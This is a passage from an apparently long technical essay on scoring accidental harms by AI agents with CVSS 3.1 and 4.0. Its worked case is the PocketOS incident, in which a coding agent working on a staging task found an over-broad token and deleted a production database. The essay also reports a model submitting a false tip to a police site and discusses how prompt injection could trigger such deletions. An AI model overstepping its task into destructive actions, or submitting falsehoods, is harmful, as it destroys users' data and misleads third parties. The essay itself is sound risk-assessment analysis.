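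The constant does matter once the company compares accidents across products. Suppose another team uses the network reading to score an accident with only a limited loss of integrity and availability. The impact term is 2.51, and the unrounded total is 6.401, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5. This minor accident outranks the PocketOS deletion, which lost everything but scored 6.0 under the user reading. The same problem arises when a company puts accidents in the same queue as ordinary vulnerabilities, whose exploitability values describe real attackers.

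None of the sources here measures how much these metrics vary between accidents, but there is some evidence about attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 published attacks on language models and found that several CVSS metrics varied little or not at all. Eight of the attacks try to work out whether particular data was in a model's training set. All eight had the same values for Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction. They differed only in Attack Complexity, so six scored 8.6 and two scored 6.8.

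Three language models produced those scores, and the researchers averaged them and reviewed the models' reasoning. Some of the uniformity could come from the models' scoring tendencies. In a test, the method reproduced the existing CVSS vector for seven of nine known vulnerabilities, which is encouraging, but those vectors may have been in the models' training data.

Other results show that the metrics can vary. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's own scores for attacks that corrupt a model or its data ranged from 5.3 to 9.3. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, includes CVSS 3.1 exploitability scores from 0.2 to 2.8. The attack that scored 0.2 needed physical access and administrator rights, while the one that scored 2.8 worked over a network with an ordinary account. The metrics distinguish attacks that use different routes. Accidents in one product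 have no such routes to compare, so these results give little reason to expect the metrics to vary among accidents.

Researchers have also scored whole sequences of steps. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) modelled attacks on a healthcare assistant as trees, in which an attacker must first gain a foothold and then carry out the attack. Thirteen of the 15 branches scored exactly 7.5, although they had expected full paths to separate threats that look alike in isolation. They attribute this partly to their choice of severe scenarios that an attacker could reach over a network, and they acknowledge that CVSS 3.1 gives different kinds of attack similar scores. They find the scores more useful for comparing defences, because adding a defence changes the score.

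### How often ordinary use causes the harm

Two agents with the same access that cause equally bad losses get the same CVSS score, even if one causes them far more often. For example, two companies' coding agents might each run 1,000 tasks a week. One destroys important data in one run out of 500, or about twice a week. The other does so in one run out of 100,000, or about once every two years.

CVSS has no metric for how often ordinary use triggers a harm. Leaving this frequency out is reasonable when scoring attacks, because an attacker who knows about a flaw can choose when to use it. But it affects the expected damage from accidents more than any other number does. A company would have to measure it by running the agent many times on benign instructions and counting the failures.

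The closest substitute is the Attack Requirements metric in version 4.0, which records whether an attack depends on how the system is set up or running. A value of None means the attack should work in all or most cases. Present includes attacks that an attacker may have to try several times before succeeding. FIRST's example is a race condition, where success depends on two events happening in the right order. A model that makes a destructive mistake only in some runs seems to fit Present, which lowers the score.

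The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, by CVSS SIG (the FIRST working group that maintains CVSS), gives a worked example in which raising Attack Complexity to High reduces a score from 8.7 to 7.7. Setting Attack Requirements to Present as well leaves the score at 7.7, because version 4.0 combines these two metrics into one group with only two levels, and either change alone causes the whole drop.

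CVSS 3.1 has no Attack Requirements metric, so unreliable success counts as High Attack Complexity. With Attack Vector set to Network, changing Attack Complexity from Low to High reduces the PocketOS deletion's score from 9.1 to 7.4.

A lower score for a rarer harm is defensible, but almost any accident would qualify for the reduction. Developers would notice in testing if an agent destroyed data on every run, so the accidents that reach production are mostly occasional. One failure in 500 runs and one in 100,000 both count as Present.

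A low chance of harm per attempt also protects victims less from accidents than from attacks. A failed attack takes up the attacker's time and may expose the attacker, but when an agent finishes a task without breaking anything, its user gives it another. A small chance of harm per run can therefore produce frequent losses at a company that uses the agent heavily.

### Exploit Maturity and EPSS

Exploit Maturity comes closer to measuring likelihood, but it is the likelihood of an attack. FIRST gives it three substantive values:

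- Attacked means that someone has reported an attack, successful or not, or that tools exist to make attacks easier.
- Proof-of-Concept means that exploit code is public, but the analyst knows of no attacks or such tools.
- Unreported means that the analyst knows of none of these.

If the analyst leaves the metric undefined, version 4.0 calculates the score as though the value were Attacked. It therefore treats an accident like a flaw that criminals are already exploiting. The resulting high score may be sensible for a harm that has happened, but it comes from a worst-case assumption about attackers. The same default applies whether the accident has happened a hundred times or someone has only imagined it.

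Filling in the Exploit Maturity metric can lower the score of a harm that has already happened. By April 2026, at least two Railway customers had lost volumes through the same API command. If nobody had reported an attack and no exploit code was public, an analyst who applied the metric literally would choose Unreported, which lowers the score.

Setting Exploit Maturity to Unreported can lower a score substantially. In one of the CVSS SIG's examples, it lowers the score from 5.4 (Medium) to 2.0 (Low) for a flaw that needs administrator rights and a user's active participation to exploit.

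The CVSS SIG wants companies to fill in this metric because only three to five per cent of CVEs have known exploits, so the default overstates the danger of most vulnerabilities. It recommends taking the values automatically from feeds that track exploitation, but an accidental harm wouldn't appear in them. A company that scored the harm as Unreported for that reason would give it a lower priority, even if it had just destroyed a database. For accidents, a company would do better to leave the metric undefined and record why.

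Exploit Code Maturity, the older metric in version 3.1, fits accidental harm slightly better. Its highest value includes flaws for which "no exploit is required (manual trigger)" and the details are widely available. A benign instruction that leads to a deletion is arguably a manual trigger, though version 4.0 dropped that phrase. The penalty for the lowest value in 3.1, Unproven, is also milder. It multiplies the base score by 0.91, which would reduce the network reading from 9.1 to 8.3.

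FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. CVSS lacks a probability for accidents, and EPSS does not supply one, because it predicts exploitation and its model is trained on evidence of attacks. EPSS also requires a CVE identifier, which an accident may never get.

If Railway's over-broad token had a CVE identifier, EPSS would estimate only the chance that an attacker would exploit it. Agents could delete volumes with such tokens every week without changing the estimate, because a valid request from a customer's own agent doesn't look like exploitation. A low EPSS score would therefore not be evidence that another accident was unlikely.

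Other measures that build on CVE records have the same limitation. *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (Westcott, 2026), an article from the security vendor Spektion, reviews two decades of attempts to make these records more useful for setting priorities, from CVSS to NIST's Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities metric. Each attempt added information about an existing vulnerability. Predicting attacks better would still not give a company an estimate of accidents.

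### Copying values from similar vulnerabilities

When analysts have no good values for a metric, they can borrow them from a similar flaw. For each attack step in their healthcare study, Nagaraja and Bahsi looked for a published CVE with a similar technique and similar access requirements, then copied its exploitability values. If several CVEs seemed suitable, they used the one that was easiest to exploit. If none matched directly, they adapted the values of a CVE with similar preconditions and recorded their reasons.

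This is a reasonable way to plan defences for a system that doesn't exist yet. It connects each number to a public record that other people can check. But checking those records shows that a match can be loose.

Nagaraja and Bahsi used CVE-2025-48956 to score agents that get stuck in endless loops with their tools. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-48956 Detail*, this flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models, lets an attacker exhaust a server's memory with a single web request containing an extremely large header. The two problems have little in common beyond exhausting a computer's resources. The vLLM attack needs no account and no help from a user, so the endless loop receives the maximum exploitability of 3.89. A loop that starts while an agent is doing a task for a logged-in user would require both an account and a request.

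Another of their categories, task mismanagement, covers tasks that go to the wrong agent or run in the wrong order. They list bugs and logic flaws as possible causes alongside deliberate manipulation. Such a bug could harm a patient with no attacker involved, but it is scored as an attack because its values are also copied from a published CVE and describe what an attacker would need.

The same would happen with PocketOS. The Network-AI flaw is an obvious comparison, because it also involved AI software deleting more than it should. Copying its values would give 7.1, but would assume an attacker who had an account on the machine and wanted to erase files. An analyst who thought the token was the main problem might instead copy the values of a hard-coded credential flaw that anyone could exploit over a network, which would give 9.1. Nagaraja and Bahsi's rule of taking the easiest exploit would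 favour 9.1. Scoring by analogy means the analyst chooses a CVE instead of an attacker, and the accident still doesn't determine which choice is right.

### Scoring the attack that an accident reveals

The best argument for keeping the exploitability metrics is that an accident shows what an attacker could do. If a coding agent can delete a production volume by mistake, someone who plants hostile text where the agent will read it may be able to cause the deletion on purpose. The analyst can score that prompt injection attack, because Attack Vector and the other exploitability metrics have their normal meanings there.

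FIRST's CVSS guidance allows analysts to score a chain of vulnerabilities in which exploiting one makes it possible to exploit another. In its example, a remote attacker uses a flaw with minor effects to get into a machine, then uses a local flaw to take it over. The combined score uses the exploitability values of the remote flaw and the impact values of the local one. For PocketOS, the exploitability values would come from a prompt injection flaw and the impact values from the over-broad token.

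Prompt injection flaws already receive CVE identifiers. Their class in the weakness catalogue, CWE-1427, covers software that builds prompts so that a model cannot distinguish outside input from the developer's instructions. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19 vulnerabilities in this class. The most recent, in the software-development platform GitLab, dates from October 2026.

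If a prompt injection attack had caused the same impact as the PocketOS accident, it would score 9.1 using Nagaraja and Bahsi's ratings, which treat prompt injection as possible over a network, with low complexity and no need for privileges or user interaction. If the attack works only after a user asks the agent to do something, User Interaction becomes Required and the score falls to 8.1. If the hostile text is also in a document that the agent opens on the developer's machine, FIRST's guidance on malicious documents favours a Local Attack Vector, which lowers the score further to 7.1. Analysts could therefore disagree by two points, but they could settle this by testing how the attack works, whereas they could not test whether the user or the agent was the attacker in the accident.

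The argument applies only if hostile text can actually reach the agent. An outsider may have no practical way to attack an agent that reads only files written by trusted staff, even though the agent can still make mistakes. An accidental deletion also doesn't prove that an attacker could reliably cause the same deletion, so a security team would have to demonstrate the attack before scoring it.

CVSS also has no metric for how easily hostile text can take over a prompt, a gap noted in *SkillVetBench* (2026), which used a language model to choose CVSS 4.0 values for agent skills (add-ons that give an agent new instructions or abilities). Two agents could therefore receive the same score even if one resists prompt injection much better than the other.

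The biggest difficulty is that a fix for attacks may do nothing to prevent accidents. Nagaraja and Bahsi estimate that cleaning up incoming text, separating data from instructions and blocking attempts to override the developer's rules would lower their prompt injection score from 7.5 to 5.9. These measures would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent had read no hostile text.

In this method, measures that only limit the damage leave exploitability unchanged. By that logic, Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would not improve these metrics, although it would have let Crane undo the mistake. A company can still use the attack score to decide how urgently to defend against prompt injection. But if it treated the problem as solved once that score fell, the accident could be just as likely as before.

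## CVSS impact metrics and the Scope change

The CVSS impact metrics mostly suit accidental harms better than the exploitability metrics do, because an analyst can record what the victim lost, such as a deleted database, without deciding who the attacker was. But the definitions of the impact metrics and the rules for applying them also refer to attackers, and a strict reading of those rules can reduce an accident's score to zero.

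### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Both versions of CVSS rate each kind of loss as None, Low or High. FIRST sets the threshold for High as follows:

- A loss of confidentiality is High if the attacker obtains everything in the system, or obtains one item whose disclosure does direct, serious harm, such as an administrator's password.
- A loss of integrity, which includes the truth of information, is High if the attacker can change any file in the system, or can change only some files but with direct, serious consequences.
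- A loss of availability is High if the attacker can shut everyone out of the system itself, such as a web, database or email service, or can cause a partial outage with direct, serious consequences.

Low covers limited losses without direct, serious consequences.

Taken literally, these definitions require an attacker. This hardly matters for confidentiality. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person, the recipient can stand in for the attacker. Integrity is slightly harder, because one reason to choose Low is that the attacker has no control over the consequences of a change, and nobody controls the consequences of an accident. But FIRST reserves Low for changes that do no direct, serious harm, so losing a production database doesn't qualify. An analyst can therefore ignore control and rate an accident by its consequences.

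### How to record deleted data

FIRST treats deleting a file mainly as a loss of integrity, though people usually describe a deleted file as unavailable. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) gives the example of a flaw in a web service that lets an attacker modify or delete all the web files in a directory. The flaw affects only integrity because the service still runs, and availability concerns the operation of the service rather than its data. The guide to version 3.1 has the same example.

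The Network-AI flaw scores 7.1 in version 3.1 with integrity and availability both rated High. Rating availability None instead would lower the ISS from 0.8064 to 0.56 and the impact term from 5.18 to 3.60, reducing the score to 5.5, or Medium. GitHub's High rating for availability is defensible because the faulty clean-up could erase any folder the tool had access to, including files that running services need.

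Published scores don't follow one convention. Here are six flaws that let an attacker delete files or folders, with six different combinations of impact values:

- A flaw in Lenovo's PC Manager has None for confidentiality and High for both integrity and availability, like the Network-AI flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2503* (2025) lists its score as 7.1 in version 3.1 and 6.9 in version 4.0.
- A flaw in the installer for ESET's security software has High for confidentiality and integrity, but None for availability. Tenable's *CVE-2025-5028* (2025) lists this version 4.0 vector, which scores 6.8, beside a version 3.0 vector that has High for integrity and availability instead.
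- A flaw in Acer's NitroSense has High for all three and scores 8.5 in version 4.0, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-9789*.
- vuln.today's *CVE-2025-23416* (2025) describes a flaw with High for integrity alone. It scores 6.9 in version 4.0.
- A flaw in a Dell management tool has High for availability alone. Vulners gives it 4.7 in version 3.1.
- A macOS flaw has Low for integrity and None for the other two. It scores 4.0 in version 3.1, according to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-28816* (2026).

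Six examples are too few to generalize from, the flaws differ, and the scores also reflect different exploitability values. Even so, an analyst who looks up how others recorded a deletion will find support for almost any answer.

Some of the variation comes from what an attacker could do next. ESET explained that deleting a file through its installer allowed an attacker to gain higher privileges, which probably explains the High rating for confidentiality. Mondoo's entry for the Acer flaw also describes it as a way to gain privileges. An agent that deletes a file by mistake doesn't normally take over the machine afterward, so using these values would overstate the harm.

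For accidents, a workable rule is to count every unwanted deletion against integrity and to add availability only when a service stops. The PocketOS deletion affects both, because the volume held the production database's data and the database couldn't run without it. Once Crane fell back on the three-month-old copy, the service worked but had the wrong data, much as in FIRST's web-file example. If the agent had deleted an archive that no running program used, availability would be None.

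### Gained access and "other negative outcome"

FIRST (2019) counts only "an increase in access, privileges gained, or other negative outcome" from successful exploitation as an impact. It tells analysts to compare the attacker's privileges before and after the attack and record the difference. If an attacker who can already read some data uses a flaw to gain the ability to change it, the analyst should rate the integrity impact and leave confidentiality at None.

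An agent that uses its owner's credentials has the same privileges before and after an accident. The PocketOS agent could read the token from the start, and Railway would have accepted it at any time, so deleting the volume gave the agent no new privileges. If the analyst considers only privileges gained, all three impacts are None, and the version 3.1 formula returns 0.0 for an accident that left car-rental firms without their bookings.

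The agent gained no new access by ending up in production, even though its task concerned staging. FIRST defines privileges as rights granted to a user or to a user's process, and Crane's intention that the agent should work in staging didn't remove any rights from the token.

A score above zero therefore depends entirely on the phrase "other negative outcome", which is broad enough to cover the loss of a production database. A strict reader could object that the outcome must still result from exploitation, and cite FIRST's glossary, which defines a successful attack as an attacker using a weakness to do harm. It seems more sensible to read the rule as a way to stop analysts from counting access that an attacker already had. The old read access in FIRST's example does no new harm, but a deletion does. Under this reading, an analyst should count the deletion, though a colleague who applied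 the rule literally could arrive at zero.

FIRST makes one exception that could matter for agents by counting repudiation, where someone can falsely deny having done something, as a loss of integrity. In its example, a system with several administrators keeps no logs, so when one of them lets an attacker in, nobody can work out who did it. The missing logs count as a loss of integrity even though the administrator never exceeded their own privileges.

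An agent that acts under its user's account can create the same uncertainty, because the logs may not distinguish the agent's commands from the user's. An analyst could therefore justify a score above zero even when the agent has gained no access. But that score would reflect the lack of evidence rather than the loss of data. At PocketOS, nobody disputed that the agent had sent the command.

### Scope in CVSS 3.1

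CVSS version 3.1 raises the score when damage reaches something under another security authority. FIRST defines a security authority as a mechanism that decides which users and programs may use which resources and enforces those decisions. Operating systems and sandboxes are examples. Everything under a single authority belongs to one security scope.

The clearest examples of a Scope change involve escapes from a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. The virtual machine and the real computer each have their own access control, so Scope is Changed if a flaw lets a program in the virtual machine delete files on the real computer. But a database that serves only one application belongs to that application's scope, even if the database has its own access control.

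When Scope is Changed, the calculation runs:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

Base score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

The constants for Privileges Required also rise, from 0.62 to 0.68 for Low and from 0.27 to 0.5 for High, so needing prior access lowers the score less.

For the Network-AI flaw, with everything else the same, the calculation becomes:

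Impact = 7.52 × 0.7774 − 3.25 × 0.7864^15 = 5.85 − 0.09 = 5.76

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 2.01

Base score = 1.08 × (5.76 + 2.01) = 8.39, which rounds up to 8.4

Changing the Scope metric raises the score from 7.1 to 8.4, although the attacker destroys the same files. The new impact formula adds 0.58 points, the higher Privileges Required constant adds 0.18, and the 1.08 multiplier adds 0.62.

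The same change has uneven effects on the three readings of the PocketOS deletion, which differ only in who plays the attacker:

| Reading | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| User | 6.0 (Medium) | 7.9 (High) |
| Agent | 6.6 (Medium) | 7.9 (High) |
| Network | 9.1 (Critical) | 10.0 (Critical) |

The score rises most under the user reading, which assumes administrator rights, because the constant for those rights almost doubles when Scope changes. An analyst who decides that the deletion crossed a boundary can therefore raise its rating from Medium to High without finding any further damage.

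### Whether a valid token crosses a boundary

The PocketOS incident may not count as a Scope change, even though it involved two security authorities. The agent ran on a developer's machine, while Railway controlled access to the volume. But FIRST gives several examples in which reaching another system isn't enough to change Scope. An attacker who gets into a database through a web application usually causes no Scope change if the two share credentials. There is also no change if the application already had "a valid path across the trust boundary".

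Railway accepted the token as valid, so by FIRST's reasoning the agent went through a boundary that was open to it, and Scope is Unchanged. The token did not enforce the boundary that mattered to Crane, the one between staging and production.

NIST's practice supports this answer. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Talos as of 03/20/2026* (NIST, 2026) compares NIST's metric values with those of Talos, a security research group that assigns CVE identifiers. For one flaw, Talos rated Scope as Changed and NIST rated it Unchanged, noting "No identification of security boundaries being crossed." An analyst who wants the higher score has to identify the security boundary that was crossed, which would be difficult for PocketOS.

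Scope has a perverse effect on accident scores, because a missing control can keep the score down. Crane's broad token let the agent delete the volume without defeating a control. If the token had allowed changes only to web domains, the agent would have had to defeat one, and the analyst could have chosen Changed, which raises the score. This makes some sense for attacks, because a flaw that defeats a control is worse, but in an accident the missing control is often the main thing that went wrong.

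### Subsequent systems in CVSS 4.0

Version 4.0 has no Scope metric. Tenable's *CVSSv4 Is Coming* explains that users found it confusing and hard to measure, and Rapid7 (2023) describes it as often criticised and misused. Scope also loses information because version 3.1 has only one set of impact metrics. When Scope is Changed, the analyst rates whichever of the two damaged components was harmed more.

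In version 4.0, the analyst rates confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any subsequent systems (other systems harmed through the flaw). The vector can therefore record both a minor leak in one place and total destruction in another.

The new arrangement can also lower a score. FIRST uses a flaw in the MySQL database, CVE-2013-0375, as an example in both guides. The flaw causes limited losses of confidentiality and integrity beyond the vulnerable component. It scores 6.4 in version 3.1, with a changed Scope, and 5.1 in version 4.0, where FIRST records the same losses only for subsequent systems.

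The analyst still has to decide where the vulnerable system ends. For this, FIRST defines a "system of interest" as a set of computing logic with a coherent function and a coherent set of security policies. A system that exists only to serve another counts as part of it, so a database used solely by a smart speaker is part of the smart speaker.

An analyst could draw the boundary around the PocketOS deletion in at least three ways:

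| Vulnerable system | Impact on the vulnerable system | Impact on subsequent systems |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | None | Integrity High, availability High |
| The agent and the cloud account | Integrity High, availability High | None |
| The whole company | Integrity High, availability High | None, unless customers' own systems failed |

With the narrow boundary, the loss falls entirely on another system, because Cursor worked as well after the deletion as before it. If the boundary also includes the cloud account, the same loss falls within the vulnerable system. The impact values then match those of Lenovo's deletion flaw, so the incident would score 6.9 if the analyst also copied that flaw's exploitability values. That score is Medium, whereas the Lenovo flaw is rated High under version 3.1.

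Extending the boundary to the whole company leaves the vector and the score of 6.9 unchanged. PocketOS kept its payment histories, calendars and emails, but the loss was still serious enough for High. The rental firms are outside this boundary, though they may not count as subsequent systems. In FIRST's example of a crashed web server, the analyst treats the effect on users as secondary and leaves it out. A firm that only looked up its bookings in PocketOS was a user. The analyst could rate a rental firm's loss only if one of the firm's own systems failed.

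The right boundary depends on which flaw the analyst is scoring. If the flaw is in Cursor or the model, the smart-speaker rule favours the narrow boundary, because the production database served PocketOS's rental software and so belongs with that software, not the coding agent. If the flaw is Railway's over-broad token or its immediate deletion, the volume is part of the vulnerable service, and the loss belongs there. The company-wide boundary fits none of these flaws, since the company isn't a product, but it could suit an internal incident review.

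The valid token is harder to score in version 4.0 than in version 3.1. FIRST kept its example about a valid path but now concludes from it that there is no impact on a subsequent system. If the agent alone is the vulnerable system, all six impact metrics would then be None and the score would be 0.0. Yet FIRST also tells analysts in its specification to record every impact outside the vulnerable system.

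An analyst can avoid the contradiction by following the shared-credentials example, which puts an application and its database in the same security scope. By that reasoning, the working token would make the agent and the Railway account one system, and the deletion would count in full. This is the best available answer for PocketOS, although it fits poorly with the smart-speaker rule.

### When every serious loss is High

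The High rating covers a wide range of losses, because either a total loss or a partial loss with direct, serious consequences is enough. An agent that deletes one important table can therefore receive the same ratings as one that deletes all of a company's data. If the PocketOS agent had erased only that weekend's reservations, the renters would still have arrived to find no record of their bookings, and the analyst could still have chosen High.

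This is defensible, because the amount of data is a poor guide to harm. A small table of bookings may matter more than years of old logs. But the two deletions differ in how many people they affect and how much work they take to repair, and a company ranking its accidents would want to know both.

The loss of detail is worse for accidents because little else in the score varies. If a company always uses the agent reading and leaves Scope Unchanged, an accidental deletion that discloses nothing can have only five scores above zero: 2.8, 3.9, 5.0, 5.6 and 6.6. PocketOS already scores 6.6, and an agent that erased every record at a large hospital would score the same.

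The cap of 10.0 hides differences between the highest scores. In the network reading with a changed Scope, the PocketOS deletion comes to 10.42 before the cap. Adding a total loss of confidentiality would raise it to 10.73, but both are capped at 10.0. The deletion, at one small company, could therefore tie with Log4Shell, one of the best-known vulnerabilities on the internet, which also scores 10.0. Log4Shell was a flaw in a widely used logging library that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* gives its vector, which has a changed Scope and High for all three impacts.

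Version 4.0 still has this problem. FIRST grouped about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets and asked experts to compare their severity. It then ranked the sets with the Elo method, used in chess ratings, and fitted them to a scale of 101 possible scores. Because the experts compared combinations of metric values, the method can't recover a difference between two harms that the analyst lost by choosing High for both.

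Some differences between vectors change the version 4.0 score more than the version 3.1 score. Adding a High loss of confidentiality to the Lenovo values raises the version 3.1 score from 7.1 to 7.8 and the version 4.0 score from 6.9 to 8.5. The larger increase helps to distinguish a deletion from a deletion combined with a leak, but it doesn't help to distinguish a small deletion from a large one.

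### Harms that fit none of the three

Agents can also do harm without exposing, corrupting or blocking anything. Suppose an agent with access to a company card orders 500 chairs when its user wanted five. The shop's website works, its records correctly show an order for 500 chairs, and nobody has seen anything secret. The harm is the money spent on the extra chairs, and FIRST leaves financial losses outside CVSS.

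An analyst determined to score the unwanted purchase could call it a limited loss of integrity, since it changed data in a way the owner didn't want. That gives a score of 2.8 in the agent reading. The score would be the same for six chairs, 500 chairs, or a few changed lines in a file nobody needed.

CVSS impact metrics capture only some of the harm from unwanted messages. If an agent sends a client's contract to a competitor, the confidentiality metric covers the harm well. But if it tells every client that the company is closing, the email system has worked correctly, and the damage is to the company's reputation and the clients' plans, which aren't properties of a computer system.

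A real case is harder to classify. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Integrity is the closest match, because it concerns whether information is true and the police now had a false statement in their system, but a tip line collects unverified claims, and its records accurately showed what the model had submitted. The public form was also a valid path into the system, so an analyst who followed FIRST's example could rate the impact on the police as None. The main danger is that detectives waste time on the false tip or suspect an innocent person. CVSS has no base metric for either, and the safety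 value in version 4.0's environmental metrics covers only physical injury.

FIRST allows other groups to extend CVSS for fields such as privacy and safety. New metrics must go in a separate group with their own vector string, and the existing definitions and formulas must stay as they are. A company could use an extension to record money spent or people contacted by mistake. But any score from an extension has to adjust an existing CVSS score, so the company would still have to score the accidental chair order as if an attacker had caused it before it could add the price.

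## CVSS environmental and supplemental metrics

A company can use the environmental metrics to adjust a base score that fits its agents poorly. Some of these metrics don't require an attacker, which makes them more promising for scoring accidents than most of CVSS.

### Security requirements

The three security requirements are the Confidentiality Requirement (CR), the Integrity Requirement (IR) and the Availability Requirement (AR). The company rates each one Low, Medium or High, depending on whether a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would probably have a limited, serious or catastrophic effect on the organisation or people associated with it. FIRST counts customers among those people, so the requirements can cover harm to the rental firms, which the base impact metrics leave out. The rating does not depend on what caused the loss.

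FIRST also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the integrity requirement should be High for a system that holds payment records or personal data. The availability requirement should be High for a system without full redundancy that must be running again within 24 hours, Medium if one to five days is acceptable, and Low if the company can wait longer. The PocketOS production database held reservations and payments, and renters were at the counter the next morning, so both requirements would be High. A staging copy that nobody needs this week would be Low on both, unless someone had filled it with real customer data.

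In version 3.1, each requirement multiplies the matching impact constant by 0.5 for Low, 1 for Medium or 1.5 for High. An unset requirement has the same effect as Medium. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the calculation, which for an unchanged Scope is:

Modified ISS = 1 − (1 − C × CR) × (1 − I × IR) × (1 − A × AR), capped at 0.915

Environmental score = 6.42 × Modified ISS + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up

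The vector for the Network-AI flaw has a base score of 7.1, with High losses of integrity and availability and an exploitability term of 1.83. If the erased folder belonged to a staging copy, with both requirements Low, the score is:

Modified ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56 × 0.5)² = 1 − 0.72² = 0.4816

Environmental score = 6.42 × 0.4816 + 1.83 = 4.93, which rounds up to 5.0

If it belonged to a production system, with both requirements High, the score is:

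Modified ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56 × 1.5)² = 1 − 0.16² = 0.9744, which the cap reduces to 0.915

Environmental score = 6.42 × 0.915 + 1.83 = 7.71, which rounds up to 7.8

The same deletion is therefore Medium in staging and High in production, and nobody had to imagine a different attacker to get that result.

The cap makes it harder to distinguish harms at the upper end of the scale. It is almost exactly the ISS for three High losses, so deleting production data scores 7.8, the same as deleting it and leaking all of it. A single High requirement is enough to reach the cap here, so a second one doesn't change the score.

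The requirements also can't settle who the attacker was. Applying them to the three readings of the PocketOS deletion gives these scores:

| Reading | Staging copy (IR and AR Low) | Base score | Production (IR and AR High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 3.9 (Low) | 6.0 (Medium) | 6.7 (Medium) |
| Agent | 4.5 (Medium) | 6.6 (Medium) | 7.3 (High) |
| Network | 7.0 (High) | 9.1 (Critical) | 9.8 (Critical) |

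Losing a staging copy scores higher under the network reading than losing the production database does under the user reading. But within any one reading, the production loss scores well above the staging loss. A company that always uses the same reading can therefore get a reasonable ranking from the requirements, which it couldn't get from the exploitability metrics.

### What changed in version 4.0

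Version 4.0 treats an unset security requirement as High, so setting one can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. A team that only marks its production systems as High therefore changes no scores. It has to set lower requirements for its unimportant systems instead.

The lookup table behind version 4.0 also distinguishes only whether at least one High loss on the vulnerable system coincides with a High requirement. If the team marks the availability requirement Low for a staging copy but forgets the integrity requirement, the score falls only slightly, because the deletion still combines a High loss of integrity with a High requirement. The choice between Medium and Low likewise makes only a small difference.

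Assuming the worst is sensible for a vulnerability that nobody has examined. But when a company has many agent accidents to sort, this assumption makes them all look like production incidents until someone fills in the environmental metrics for each one.

### Modified base metrics

The modified base metrics let a company replace a base value with one that fits its own setup. The modified exploitability metrics still describe an attacker, so using them to score an accident mostly raises the same question again of who the attacker was.

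Modified User Interaction is a partial exception. *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019), a scoring guide that MITRE produced for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists changes a hospital could make that affect this metric. The hospital could set a device to ask for permission before acting, or it could remove that protection by disabling the prompts or running a script that accepts every warning. Removing the protection is much like letting a coding agent run commands without approval.

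Adding a confirmation prompt lowers the production score above only from 7.8 to 7.3, even though the prompt might have prevented the deletion. The metric also can't reflect whether anyone reads the prompts.

The modified impact metrics are more useful because they describe what the agent could destroy given the company's own controls. In one of FIRST's examples, a company runs a service with reduced privileges and lowers all three impacts from High to Low. A company could similarly confine an agent's token to a volume of little value and lower integrity and availability to Low. With the requirements unset, the deletion that scored 7.1 would then score 4.4 in version 3.1. If the token couldn't reach any data, the impacts would be None and the score would be 0.0.

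A narrower token therefore lowers the score, as it should, whereas under the Scope metric the missing restriction kept the score down. Railway's 48-hour delay is harder to record because the impact metric definitions don't mention an undo period, though Low seems fair for a volume its owner can restore in a few minutes.

### The Safety value

Modified metrics can also raise a score. Version 4.0 adds a value for physical injury, called Safety, which an analyst can assign to the modified integrity or availability impact on subsequent systems. Those impacts can include harm to people only in the environmental metrics.

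The threshold comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, which sorts consequences into four categories:

| Category | Consequence | Does the Safety value apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | Yes |
| Critical | One death | Yes |
| Marginal | Major injuries to one or more people | Yes |
| Negligible | Minor injuries at worst | No |

In CVSS, Safety applies only if an injury is a predictable result of someone exploiting the vulnerability. An analyst could apply the same test to an accident instead of an exploit. Safety would then apply to an agent erasing a hospital's medication schedule if a missed or repeated dose could predictably cause a patient major injury.

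Version 4.0 sorts subsequent-system impacts into three levels, and only Safety reaches the highest. Safety is therefore one of the few ways to raise the score of a deletion already rated High for every loss. But it has the same value for one major injury as for a hundred deaths. It also doesn't cover harm without injury, so it would not affect the PocketOS score.

### Who sets the values, and when

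According to FIRST, only the customer has the information needed to set the environmental metrics. This is a problem for a red team that looks for dangerous behaviour at the agent's maker before release. The team might find that an agent sometimes deletes the wrong volume, but it can't know whether a particular customer keeps test data or bookings there. If it leaves the security requirements unset, the score is the same in both cases.

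The red team could publish separate scores for named situations, such as 5.0 for a staging copy and 7.8 for production. Coley and Chase give similar advice to medical-device analysts, who may score scenarios separately and then combine the results or take the highest. Customers could use the score for the situation closest to their own. The scores would still be illustrations, since the maker would be guessing how people use the product.

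The customer faces a different problem, because an agent's reach can change during a run. At PocketOS, an analyst scoring a possible deletion that morning would reasonably have set the security requirements to Low, because the agent was working in staging. Once the agent found the token, the appropriate score on the baseline vector rose from 5.0 to 7.8, although nobody had changed the agent, its instructions or the company's systems.

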